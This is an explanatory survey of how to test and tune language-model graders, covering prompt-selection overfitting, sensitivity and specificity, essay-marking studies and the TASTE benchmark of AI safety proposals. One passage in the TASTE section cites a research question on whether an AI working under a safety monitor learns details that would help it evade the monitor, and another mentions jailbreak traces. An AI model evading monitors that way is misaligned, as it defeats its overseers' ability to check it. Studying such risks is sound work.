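Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 100 labelled documents, and each prompt would give the correct verdict on 70% of all documents. Each prompt's measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points, so some will score above 70% by luck. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above 70%, or about 77%. Picking the prompt with that score is overfitting, because the team is choosing it for how well it suits these 100 documents.

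Ten versions of one prompt will misjudge many of the same documents, which makes the effect smaller. Let d be the share of documents on which one of two prompts is right and the other wrong. For ten equally accurate prompts and n documents,

expected overstatement = 1.54 × √(d / 2n)

With independent errors, d is 42%, which gives the seven-point overstatement above. If d is only 10%, the overstatement is 3.4 points and the best prompt will look about 73% accurate. An unusually easy or hard sample also raises or lowers all ten scores together, but the two are equally likely.

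A held-out set removes the overstatement, because luck on the first 100 documents has no effect on the next 100. The chosen prompt will score 70% on the held-out set on average. A single test on 100 documents still has a standard error of 4.6 points, and halving that error takes 400 documents.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the overstatement by scoring prompts on 600 held-out items. Their tasks were classification and maths problems with known answers, not grading, but the statistics of choosing a prompt are the same. One program they tested was GEPA, a widely used search method that keeps a pool of prompts and revises them based on their failures. They started it from an already strong prompt and varied the number of items it used to choose the winner.

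| Task | Items used to choose | Reported gain | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 16 | 25.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Sorting questions by type | 256 | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Sorting bank customers' queries | 16 | 25.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Sorting bank customers' queries | 256 | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |

In a simpler search, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they were meant to replace. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That is still too large an error to confirm a gain of a few points. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming one would take a few hundred items.

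### Moving the pass mark or improving discrimination

A tuned prompt can agree with experts more often because it distinguishes good documents from bad ones more accurately, or only because it has become stricter or more lenient. Telling these apart requires both sensitivity, the share of good documents that the grader passes, and specificity, the share of bad documents that it fails.

Suppose a grader gives bad documents an average score of 5 and good ones an average of 6, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A second grader separates the groups better, giving good documents an average of 7.

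| Grader | Pass mark | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 93% | 31% |
| First | 5.5 | 69% | 69% |
| First | 6.5 | 31% | 93% |
| Second | 5.5 | 93% | 69% |
| Second | 6.5 | 69% | 93% |

Moving the first grader's pass mark reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The second grader can match the first on either kind of error and do better on the other.

Overall accuracy hides this difference when one kind of document is rare. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe two graders that looked for rule violations in 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 8.3% contained one. The first caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other answers. The second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second was more accurate overall (90% against 85%), mainly because most answers were clean. Collot and colleagues recommend comparing graders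 by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which favours the first grader (81% against 75%). It ranks graders in the same order as Youden's J, the statistic on which they base the recommendation:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The first grader has a J of 0.61 and the second 0.49. The difference between two systems' grades is the true difference multiplied by J. If one chatbot breaks the rules 10 percentage points more often than another, the gap will be 6.1 points in the first grader's grades and 4.9 in the second's.

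J weights both errors equally, which suits comparisons between systems but not every use. When researchers screen studies for a literature review, wrongly excluding a relevant study can be worse than reading an irrelevant one. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) therefore weights the two errors differently during tuning, but reports the ordinary measures on held-out records.

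A prompt that asks only for "pass" or "fail" lets the model choose the cut-off. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), comparing two such graders means comparing arbitrary points on two different curves. The paper's solution is to ask for a score and apply the cut-off afterwards. The team can then set the strictness directly instead of relying on a word like "rigorous" to change it by the right amount. The cut-off should come from the tuning set, since choosing it on the held-out set would also be overfitting.

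### SoundnessBench

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a prompt tells graders of research proposals to be stricter. They started with 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose reviews are public. They kept those whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores for soundness, and dropped those with middling scores. A language model then rebuilt the original proposal from each paper, keeping close to its wording but omitting the results. A second check compared the extracted claims with the paper. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 weak according to the reviewers.

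Twelve models read each proposal's hypothesis and experimental plan, wrote a justification, and then rated its rigour as high or low. The standard prompt described both categories. In the stricter prompt, the instruction was to choose "low" unless the plan clearly showed strong rigour.

| Model | Weak approved, standard | Sound approved, standard | Weak approved, strict | Sound approved, strict |
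|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |

The project's website, which describes an earlier version, gives the 36.2% as 36.1%.

The strict prompt prevented most wrong approvals, but it also led the models to reject almost two thirds of the sound proposals. Average J was 0.18 under the standard prompt and 0.16 under the strict one, so the models distinguished sound from weak proposals no better than before. GPT-5.4, which had the highest J under the standard prompt, rejected all 1,099 proposals under the strict one.

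Claude Opus 4.6's J rose from 0.25 to 0.39, probably because the strict prompt moved a very lenient pass mark towards the middle. The prompt doesn't seem to have helped the model separate the two groups of proposals. If its judgments follow bell curves like those in the earlier example, the groups were about 1.3 standard deviations apart under the standard prompt and 1.0 under the strict one. The gain in J is still useful, and a team could get it by tuning strictness alone.

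The reviewers had read finished papers, so they may have marked down good plans for faults in execution that no reader of the plan could have seen. To test this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. Under the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of weak proposals by the researchers' labels and 65.3% by the reviewers' labels for the same 327, so the models' leniency is not a product of reviewers having seen the results. Under the strict prompt, the models recognised 32.5% of the proposals that the researchers considered sound.

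The objection is partly right about the sound proposals. The published percentages imply that the researchers agreed with the reviewers on 260 of the 327 proposals, a kappa of about 0.53. The researchers accepted only 69 (58%) of the 119 proposals that the reviewers had rated sound, so the merits of some good papers are hard to see in the plan. But they also rejected 92% of the weak ones, which gives them a J of 0.50 against the reviewers' labels. The best J for any model and prompt on these proposals was 0.38, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt. People who read only the plan evidently saw more in it than the models did, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

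In SoundnessBench, Ho and colleagues tested two prompts and tuned neither to the labels. The standard prompt also mentions "weak scientific contribution" and trivial hypotheses, which are not quite what the reviewers' soundness scores measure. The experiment is good evidence that telling a grader to be strict doesn't make it better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. It doesn't show how much a prompt tuned on a few hundred labelled proposals would improve J.

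### What tuning can and cannot fix

Tuning can correct a misread criterion by adding the missing rule to the prompt. One weak proposal in SoundnessBench claimed its speech-processing method would save computation, but listed no measure of computation. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and still rated the proposal highly. Ho and colleagues suspect that models sometimes identify a weakness but give it too little weight. A rule to fail any proposal that doesn't measure a benefit it claims might change such ratings, but nobody has tested this on these proposals. A grader that is too strict or too lenient is even easier to correct, by changing the cut-off.

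Tuning a prompt cannot supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks. GPT-5.4 noticed crude faults in SoundnessBench's proposals. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, the model's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But it approved more than a third of the weak proposals, whose faults were usually subtler. Spotting a subtle fault can require knowing, for example, that a plan's comparison method is obsolete.

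*HALLMARK* (2026) tests graders that look for made-up citations. It used GEPA, a prompt search method, to tune the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 200 labelled entries, and tested the result on 831 others. The larger Claude Opus 4.7, with an untuned prompt, caught 90% of the made-up citations, far more than the tuned Haiku, at a similar rate of false alarms.

The disagreements in the tuning set usually show which problem a team has. If the grader's reasons mention the right facts but draw the wrong conclusion, a clearer rule may help. If its reasons repeatedly omit the decisive fact, the team can add reference material to the prompt, switch to a stronger model or give those documents to an expert.

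## Graders that are consistent but wrong

A grader can give the same verdict on every run without measuring the quality it is supposed to measure. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) points out that whether a grader's scores are valid also depends on how people use them.

Averaging repeated runs of a biased grader gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score. Suppose an essay deserves 600 points out of 1,000 and a grader scores it 56 points too low on average, the typical offset of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Sunkavalli's audit on Brazilian essays. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 43 points, which is about average for the models in that audit, 95% of single runs fall between 459 and 629, a range that includes the right score. The average of 25 runs will almost always fall between 527 and 561, which excludes it.

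Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the bias either. When Sunkavalli reran 11 of the models at temperature zero, their scores became more repeatable, but no model's average moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

Exam marking is a good place to look for such errors because universities already have human marks for thousands of scripts.

### Psychology essays from three universities

OpRaise, a project led by the University of Cambridge, compared human and machine marks on 761 undergraduate psychology essays. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* gave the first results in May 2026, and *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gave the full analysis in October.

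The essays came from 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, and staff had already marked them for the students' degrees. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the essays again at temperature zero. The team tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the essays, then tested each model's lowest-error prompt on the other 608.

The models' marks hardly changed between runs. When OpRaise had them mark 100 essays again over five days, Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks to 99% of the essays, Claude Opus 4.6 to 98% and GPT-5.4 to 84%. The models' marks agreed much less closely with the human markers' marks. British universities group marks into five bands: first (70 or more), upper second (60–69), lower second (50–59), third (40–49) and fail. The table shows how often a weighted average of the three models' marks fell in the same band as the human mark.

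| University | Same band as the human mark | Typical error (root mean square) | Standard deviation of human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 7.3 points | 9.0 points |
| Nottingham | 53% | 6.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 10.5 points | 11.2 points |

At two of the three universities, the models did little better than a marker who gave every essay the university's average mark. That marker's typical error would equal the standard deviation in the last column. The models' typical error was 19% lower than this at Cambridge but only 4% to 6% lower at the other two, even though their prompts included the usual distribution of grades. At Manchester Metropolitan, 36% of the essays had a human mark in the 60s, so a marker who gave every essay an upper second would have matched the human grade band slightly more often than the models did. The models' marks still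 carried some information, because they ranked the essays better than chance.

The later analysis mostly rules out the range of grades as the reason accuracy differed between universities. *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the University of Cambridge's news release for the May report, says the researchers suspected this cause and describes the range as narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, but Nottingham's marks had the smallest standard deviation. The average error at Manchester Metropolitan was 3.1 points larger than at Cambridge, and Corsi and colleagues attribute only 0.4 of those points to the mix of grades. The rest arose among essays in the same band. Each essay had only one agreed human mark, so the study can't show whether the models marked Manchester Metropolitan's essays less well or the human marks there were less consistent.

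### Bias towards middle marks

All three models gave weak essays too many marks and strong essays too few.

| Human mark | Average machine mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or more | −11.9 |

Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, which would appear even with a perfect grader. Some essays get a human mark below 50 because the marker was unusually harsh, and a perfect grader would mark those essays higher. It would also mark some of the firsts lower, because their markers were unusually generous.

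Its size depends on how well human markers agree. If the marks of two equally good markers have a correlation of r, two pieces of work that a human marked 10 points apart would be 10 × r points apart, on average, when marked by a perfect grader. Earlier studies of British psychology marking, cited by Corsi and colleagues, found correlations between 0.47 and 0.93, so a perfect grader's gap would be between 4.7 and 9.3 points. The models' gap was only 2.5 to 3 points, so they do seem to pull marks towards the middle, though by less than it appears from the table.

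Sunkavalli tested for the same bias on four sets of English essays that two people had marked independently. To avoid regression to the mean, Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first person's marks and compared the models' marks with the second person's. The bias towards the middle was clear in two sets and absent in a third. In the fourth, a set of long stories, the models spread the marks too widely. A team therefore needs to test for this bias on its own documents.

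A marker who can't tell how good an essay is will make the smallest errors by staying near the average. Corsi and colleagues chose the prompts that produced the smallest errors, so their method may have favoured marks near the average. But some of the prompts warned the models against giving too many middling marks, and this didn't make any model more accurate.

Correcting the marks afterwards helped only a little. Adding 3.9 points to every Claude mark reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Stretching the marks to match the spread of the human marks raised the weighted kappa further, from 0.46 to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6 points because it also magnified the errors on individual essays.

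Combining the models didn't remove the bias, because they made similar mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that their marks are right.

### Length and complex sentences

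OpRaise reported that the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used more complex sentences or had a wider vocabulary. In the full analysis, Corsi and colleagues combined 33 features of each essay into six groups, and the group that included length was the strongest predictor of both human and machine marks. An increase of one standard deviation in this group went with 0.98 more points from the human markers and 0.84 more from the models. Length still had more influence on the models' ranking of the essays, because their marks covered a narrower range. Longer essays may contain more of what the question asks for.

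The evidence on complex sentences is clearer. A similar increase in sentence complexity was associated with 0.34 more points from the models and almost none (0.01) from the human markers. The six groups, together with the university, explained 39% of the variation in the three models' average marks and 11% in the human marks. Averaging raises the 39% figure by removing some random variation, but the same factors still explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's own marks.

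These are correlations, so the models may be giving higher marks for some other quality that tends to accompany complex sentences. To test this, researchers could rewrite essays with longer or shorter sentences, keep the argument the same, and have the models mark both versions.

### Harshness in a pre-registered audit

In the psychology study, the models marked a few points too low on average. Other studies have found the opposite. Smith, Shore and Francis had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays, and the marks were typically higher than the human ones, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). The direction of the bias therefore can't be assumed.

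Sunkavalli's audit offers the most detailed evidence on harshness. In addition to the 219-point spread on the Brazilian essays, it found that the average marks of the harshest and mildest models on the English essays differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set. The two trained people who marked each set differed by about 1%.

Such differences matter most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite. Using 100 human-marked essays to correct the model's average score cut these false fails to 10%, but 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed, because the model still misjudged individual essays.

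Sunkavalli wrote down the predictions and the tests for them before collecting the main data, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as an expected one. No outside body recorded the date, however. The predictions fared as follows:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Models differ substantially in harshness | Supported |
| Correcting for harshness changes which model agrees best with people | No change larger than chance could produce |
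| Scores on one criterion spill over into others more than with trained human markers | Narrowly supported, then reversed in a fairer comparison |
| One or two runs are enough for repeatable scores | Supported |
| The best model is as accurate as a second trained human | Failed on three of four sets of English essays |
| A new version changes a model's harshness but not its agreement with people | Refuted, because agreement usually changed too |

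Whether the models showed more spill-over than humans depended on which essays were compared. Sunkavalli first compared the models' scores on Brazilian essays with human scores on English ones, and the models showed slightly more spill-over. In a second comparison, where models and humans had scored the same English essays, no model showed more than the worse of the two human markers. Sunkavalli regards the question as open because the second comparison was not part of the original plan.

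In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, the newer one was either harsher or more lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the Brazilian essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 was 19 points harsher than Opus 4.5, and Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points harsher than Llama 3.3. Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year group and the next could therefore see scores drop sharply even if the students wrote equally well.

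### Physics answers and false solutions

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) deliberately misled model graders by giving them false solutions. They took 1,151 short physics questions from school exams and university textbooks, with answers written by GPT-3.5, and had three people mark each answer. Five models then marked the answers three times, once without a solution, once with the correct solution, and once with a false one. The false solutions contained an obvious change, such as a reversed sign or a result ten times too large.

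For one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, the team repeated each condition five times at temperature zero.

| Solution in the prompt | Answers with the same mark in all five runs | Average error, as a share of the available marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 18.5% |
| Correct | 93.4% | 11.2% |
| False | 89.5% | 36.9% |

Giving the grader a false solution doubled its error compared with giving it no solution, but its marks were just as repeatable. A team that checked only repeatability would have had no sign that its answer key was wrong.

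All five models became less accurate when given the false solutions. On five questions, every model gave zero to an answer that the human markers had judged fully correct. The prompt told the models to compare each answer with the solution and be strict, so they were partly following instructions. But it also told them to credit other correct methods, which they often failed to do. Yeadon and colleagues did not test whether a false solution would also mislead human markers.

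Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step reduced its error rate on the false solutions to 25.3%. DeepSeek's separate reasoning model did worse, at 39.1%, so longer reasoning does not reliably prevent these errors.

The same study included 60 scripts, each with five short essays on topics such as the philosophy of science. DeepSeek-V3.2 graded every script six times at temperature zero, and no script got the same total every time. Comparing this with the short questions is somewhat unfair, because most of those carried only one or two marks, which left little room for variation, while a script's total could be anything from 0 to 100. But only about 10% of the individual essays, each marked out of 20, got the same mark every time. The standard deviation of a script's total across the six runs was about 3 marks.

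The model still ranked the scripts fairly consistently. Its rankings from different runs correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with one another but at only about 0.1 with the human ranking. That low correlation doesn't show that the model's ranking was wrong, because the five human markers hardly agreed with one another either, with an average correlation of 0.05. At that level of agreement, even a perfect grader's marks would correlate at only about 0.4 with the average of the five markers.

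The essays also show that a small average error can be misleading. Adding examples of marked essays to the prompt reduced the average error of the five models combined from 13.4 to 3.2 marks out of 100. That was less than the average difference of 6.8 marks between two human markers, but the correlation between the models' ranking and the human one stayed near zero. The examples had human marks of between 12.2 and 14.2 out of 20, and they probably only taught the models which marks were usual. Giving every essay about 13 out of 20 would also have come close to the human average most of the time.

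### Handwritten exams

Some graders are both repeatable and close to the human marks. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) used 1,752 handwritten scripts from a Belgian engineering entrance exam, whose four parts were geometry, trigonometry, algebra and analysis.

For each question, Gemini 3.8 Flash received an image of the student's work and a list of criteria, such as whether the student had found both solutions of an equation. The model explained its reasoning and answered yes or no for each criterion. An ordinary program, not the model, then added up the points.

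Schaus and Ronval ran the grader four times on all 435 geometry scripts, using 28 criteria. The intraclass correlation between runs was 0.99. Two runs typically differed by 0.6 points out of 40, and 49% of students got the same total in all four runs. Twenty-three students passed in some runs and failed in others. Their average score was 19.9, and the pass mark was 20. The two least repeatable criteria concerned a written proof, where the model had to judge whether the student's argument was sufficient. All four runs agreed on these criteria for 88% and 92% of scripts.

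The grader's geometry marks correlated at 0.97 with the human marks and differed from them by an average of 1.9 points out of 40. The grader and the human markers agreed on who passed in 92% of cases. On the other three parts, the correlations ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 and agreement on passing ranged from 85% to 89%. Averaging the four geometry runs barely helped: single runs differed from the human marks by 1.88 to 2.01 points on average, and the combined score differed by 1.87.

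Some of the remaining differences came from human mistakes. When Schaus and Ronval checked the largest differences, they found that markers had sometimes clicked the wrong box and given full marks to a blank answer. Students had reported mistakes that lowered their marks but not those that raised them.

The study has weaknesses. Nobody independently marked the scripts a second time, so the study has no figure for agreement between human markers. The researchers adjusted the criteria on up to five scripts per question and do not mention excluding those scripts from the test, though they would be a small share of the test scripts. Schaus also developed Gradaly, the software that ran the grading.

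AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, obtained similar results on a smaller scale. Claude Opus 4.6 graded handwritten computer graphics exams in Arabic and English that included multiple-choice questions, written answers and drawings. On 20 papers, its totals correlated at 0.97 with the human marks but were on average 0.7 points higher on a 20-point scale. It graded 15 other papers twice, a week apart, and the intraclass correlation between the two sessions was 0.96. It was weakest at grading drawings, and it sometimes gave marks for the right keywords without evidence of understanding. AlGhamdi taught the course and was the only human marker, so the comparison with human marks shows agreement with only one person.

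### What separates the successes from the failures

Repeatability doesn't explain why some graders agreed with the human marks and others did not. The coefficients in this table are of different kinds, but they are similar enough to compare roughly.

| Texts | Agreement between runs | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry exam (Schaus and Ronval) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Computer graphics exam (AlGhamdi) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
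| Psychology essays (Corsi and colleagues) | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.34 to 0.67 |
| Brazilian essays (Sunkavalli) | about 0.91 | 0.47 to 0.56 |
| Physics essays (Yeadon and colleagues) | 0.82 to 0.85 | about 0.1 |

Yeadon and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. In a geometry exam, a marker can point to the step that earns the credit, whereas marking an essay means weighing its argument, relevance and style. Their own results fit this explanation. Three models also marked scientific plots from 0 to 5 for qualities such as sensible axes and labels, and their marks correlated with the human marks at 0.84 to 0.91. The plots had no detailed mark scheme, so a high correlation doesn't always require one.

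A checklist isn't enough either. In the psychology study, two of the three selected prompts told the model to mark criterion by criterion, and the marks still clustered in the middle. Giving the models the full marking rubric didn't help any of them, and it made Gemini 3 Flash less accurate. Splitting a mark into criteria probably helps most when each criterion describes something a reader can find in the document.

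Accuracy also depends on the model. With the same criteria, GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller open model, had a correlation of 0.77 with the human marks on the trigonometry exam, compared with 0.92 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the analysis exam, GLM gave almost 5 points too many out of 50. Schaus and Ronval found that it tended to accept wrong steps that looked like the right formula. Some of the gap between the geometry exam and the psychology essays may also come from the newer model.

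Another part of the gap comes from how widely the students' marks varied. The average error was similar, at 4.7% of the scale in geometry and 5.2% for the Cambridge essays, but the standard deviation of the human marks was 21% of the scale in geometry and only 9% at Cambridge. When marks are close together, errors of the same size change the ranking much more and lower the correlation. A high correlation on an exam with very strong and very weak students therefore doesn't show that a grader could separate documents of similar quality.

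These explanations are hard to separate because the exams with checkable steps also had a wide spread of marks. Researchers could test them by having one model mark the same geometry scripts twice, once with yes-or-no criteria and once with a single overall mark. If the overall marks were just as close to the human marks, the checklist would not explain why the grading worked.

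## Grading technical text when experts disagree

Research proposals, strategy papers and philosophical arguments have no answer key. They can only be graded against the opinions of qualified people, and those opinions differ, as the five markers of the physics essays showed. When two experts prefer different proposals, even a good grader has to disagree with one of them.

Even a grader that is always right can match an expert only as often as the expert is right. If one proposal in each pair is truly better, and all experts are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, that share follows from how often they agree with one another:

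highest expected score = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement between experts − 1))

If experts agree on 77% of pairs of proposals, a perfect grader should score about 87%. At 68% agreement it would score 80%, and at 53% only 62%. These estimates assume that one proposal in each pair really is better, and whether that is true depends on why the experts disagree.

### Errors, beliefs and values

Two experts might give different scores to a proposal for testing a new method of detecting deception in AI models because one of them overlooked the paragraph that describes the control group. Pointing to the paragraph corrects this careless error.

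Two experts who have read the text carefully may still expect different results. For example, one may think a method that works on small models will work on large ones, while the other doubts it. Running the experiment could settle this factual disagreement, but someone usually has to decide whether to fund it first.

Two experts may also agree about a study's likely result but disagree about its worth, which no experiment can settle. One may prefer a modest study that is sure to succeed, while the other prefers a risky one that could matter more.

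When experts grade the same text differently, a team that tunes or tests a grader should respond according to the cause. It should correct careless errors in its labels. If the experts disagree about facts, it can average their scores and treat a middling average as a sign of real uncertainty. If they disagree about values, whoever is responsible for the grades should decide which standard to use and write it into the rubric, because averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the experts holds.

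### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to get dependable labels for AI safety proposals and then tested 19 models against them. They began with 93 proposals that people had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals, and the team added others. The model then wrote new proposals of about 250 words each. The final set had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was whether an AI system that has worked under a safety monitor learns things, such as the monitor's response time, that would help it evade the monitor later.

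Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, graded the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rating their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed disagreements with their partners and revised their scores. The two pairs never discussed a question with each other, so each pair's scores provide an independent check on the other's.

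For two proposals that answer the same question, the table shows how often a researcher in one pair preferred the same proposal as a researcher in the other pair.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' unfiltered preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so they were close to useless as labels. Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose to 68% when the researchers discussed their preferences and only those held with strong confidence were counted. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It may have helped identify which judgments others shared more than it changed the judgments themselves, since researchers who were still sure after hearing a colleague's objections tended to have preferences that others shared.

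The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons and has a standard error of about 6 points, so the study can't establish that discussion improved the strong judgments, which were already at 59% before it. There is some evidence that it did. When Baig and colleagues averaged the two partners' original scores, agreement was 57%, so cancelling individual errors doesn't seem to explain the gain.

Agreement was low partly because the proposals were so similar. Of the 1,071 overall scores, 72% were a 2 or a 3, and experts often rank similar proposals differently.

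### What they disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column of the table assigns each cause to one of the kinds described earlier.

| Cause | Share | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Error |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Error |
| One didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Error |
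| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Unclear task |
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% | Belief |
| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Value |
| Other | 19% | – |

About a third of the disagreements came from errors that more careful reading, better writing or a literature search could have prevented. Another 44% came from beliefs and values, and rereading would probably not have resolved them.

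These shares are rough, because Claude Fable 5, one of the models tested in the study, summarised the transcripts, proposed the categories and assigned each disagreement to one of them. Some disagreements also have several causes. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner, citing research on whether jailbroken models lie, thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. She had not seen any relevant papers. They differed in both values and knowledge, and neither changed their preference after the discussion.

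### From scores to 92 pairs

To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs built from 50 proposals. The proposals answer different questions in 74 of these pairs and the same question in 18.

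The correct answer for each pair in TASTE is one researcher's preference. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers (38 and 27), so a model's score mostly measures how well it matches those two people.

The other researchers broadly shared those preferences, agreeing on an estimated 77% of 85 pairs. For many pairs, no single person in the other discussion group had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal at random from that group and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Excluding the four proposals that appear most often left 52 of the 85 pairs, with about 70% agreement. A range of 70% to 83% describes the human standard more fairly than the single figure of 77%.

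The session times show what such labels cost. The 45 questions made nine groups of five. For each group, four researchers spent 90 minutes grading alone and 60 minutes in discussion, so the total was

9 groups × 2.5 hours × 4 researchers = 90 person-hours

This is about one hour of expert time per usable pair, excluding recruitment and instructions. A funder who compares only proposals answering the same call would have 18 usable pairs, at five hours each.

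### Nineteen models close to chance

Each model saw every pair of proposals in both orders, with and without the questions the proposals answered. It received the researchers' rubric and had to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. The models' scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5.

A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. The 19 models' scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. If all 19 had guessed independently, their scores would typically have ranged from about 40% to 60%, almost exactly the range in the study.

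Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so guessing would spread their scores less than it would for independent models. But the same proposals recur in many pairs, so the 92 pairs carry less information than the formula assumes, and the true standard error is larger. Either way, the ranking is a poor basis for choosing a grader. A small change to the task also altered the ranking. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own judgment instead of a prediction about a researcher, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

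Ranking models reliably would require a much larger test. Suppose two models give different verdicts on 40% of pairs and one is truly 5 percentage points more accurate. The test would need about 640 independent pairs, seven times as many as TASTE contains, for that gap to reach two standard errors.

The best evidence of real skill is that Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer. Its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. If its low-effort and maximum-effort verdicts differed on 40% of the pairs, a 12-point rise would be 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be luck. The improvement also appeared on the 52 pairs without the most frequent proposals, but these tests share some pairs and labels, so they are not independent. Of the 16 models that Baig and colleagues ran at more than one level of effort,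 only Fable 5 improved in both formats, so picking it out afterwards makes the result look stronger than it is.

Release date predicted a model's score poorly. The oldest model in the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), scored 56%, and the newest, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), scored 51%. Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, the score expected by chance. This can be bad luck, or it can mean that a model consistently prefers qualities that these researchers marked down.

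### Why the models' choices differed from the researchers'

Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities, by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Max, the most sensitive model. Much of this was variation between runs, since its probabilities also moved by more than 15 points when the order stayed the same. Fable 5's probabilities moved by about 4 points in both cases, so the order seems to have had little effect on it.

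The question shown with the proposals had a clearer influence. The rubric called for judging each proposal on its merits, because all of them answered their questions well enough. But when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when they answered different questions. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of different-question pairs but only 31% of same-question pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, 16 of the 19 models did better on the same-question pairs.

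The size of this effect is uncertain because there are only 18 such pairs. Hiding the question, which had misled the models, raised their average only to about 47%, far below the researchers' 82%.

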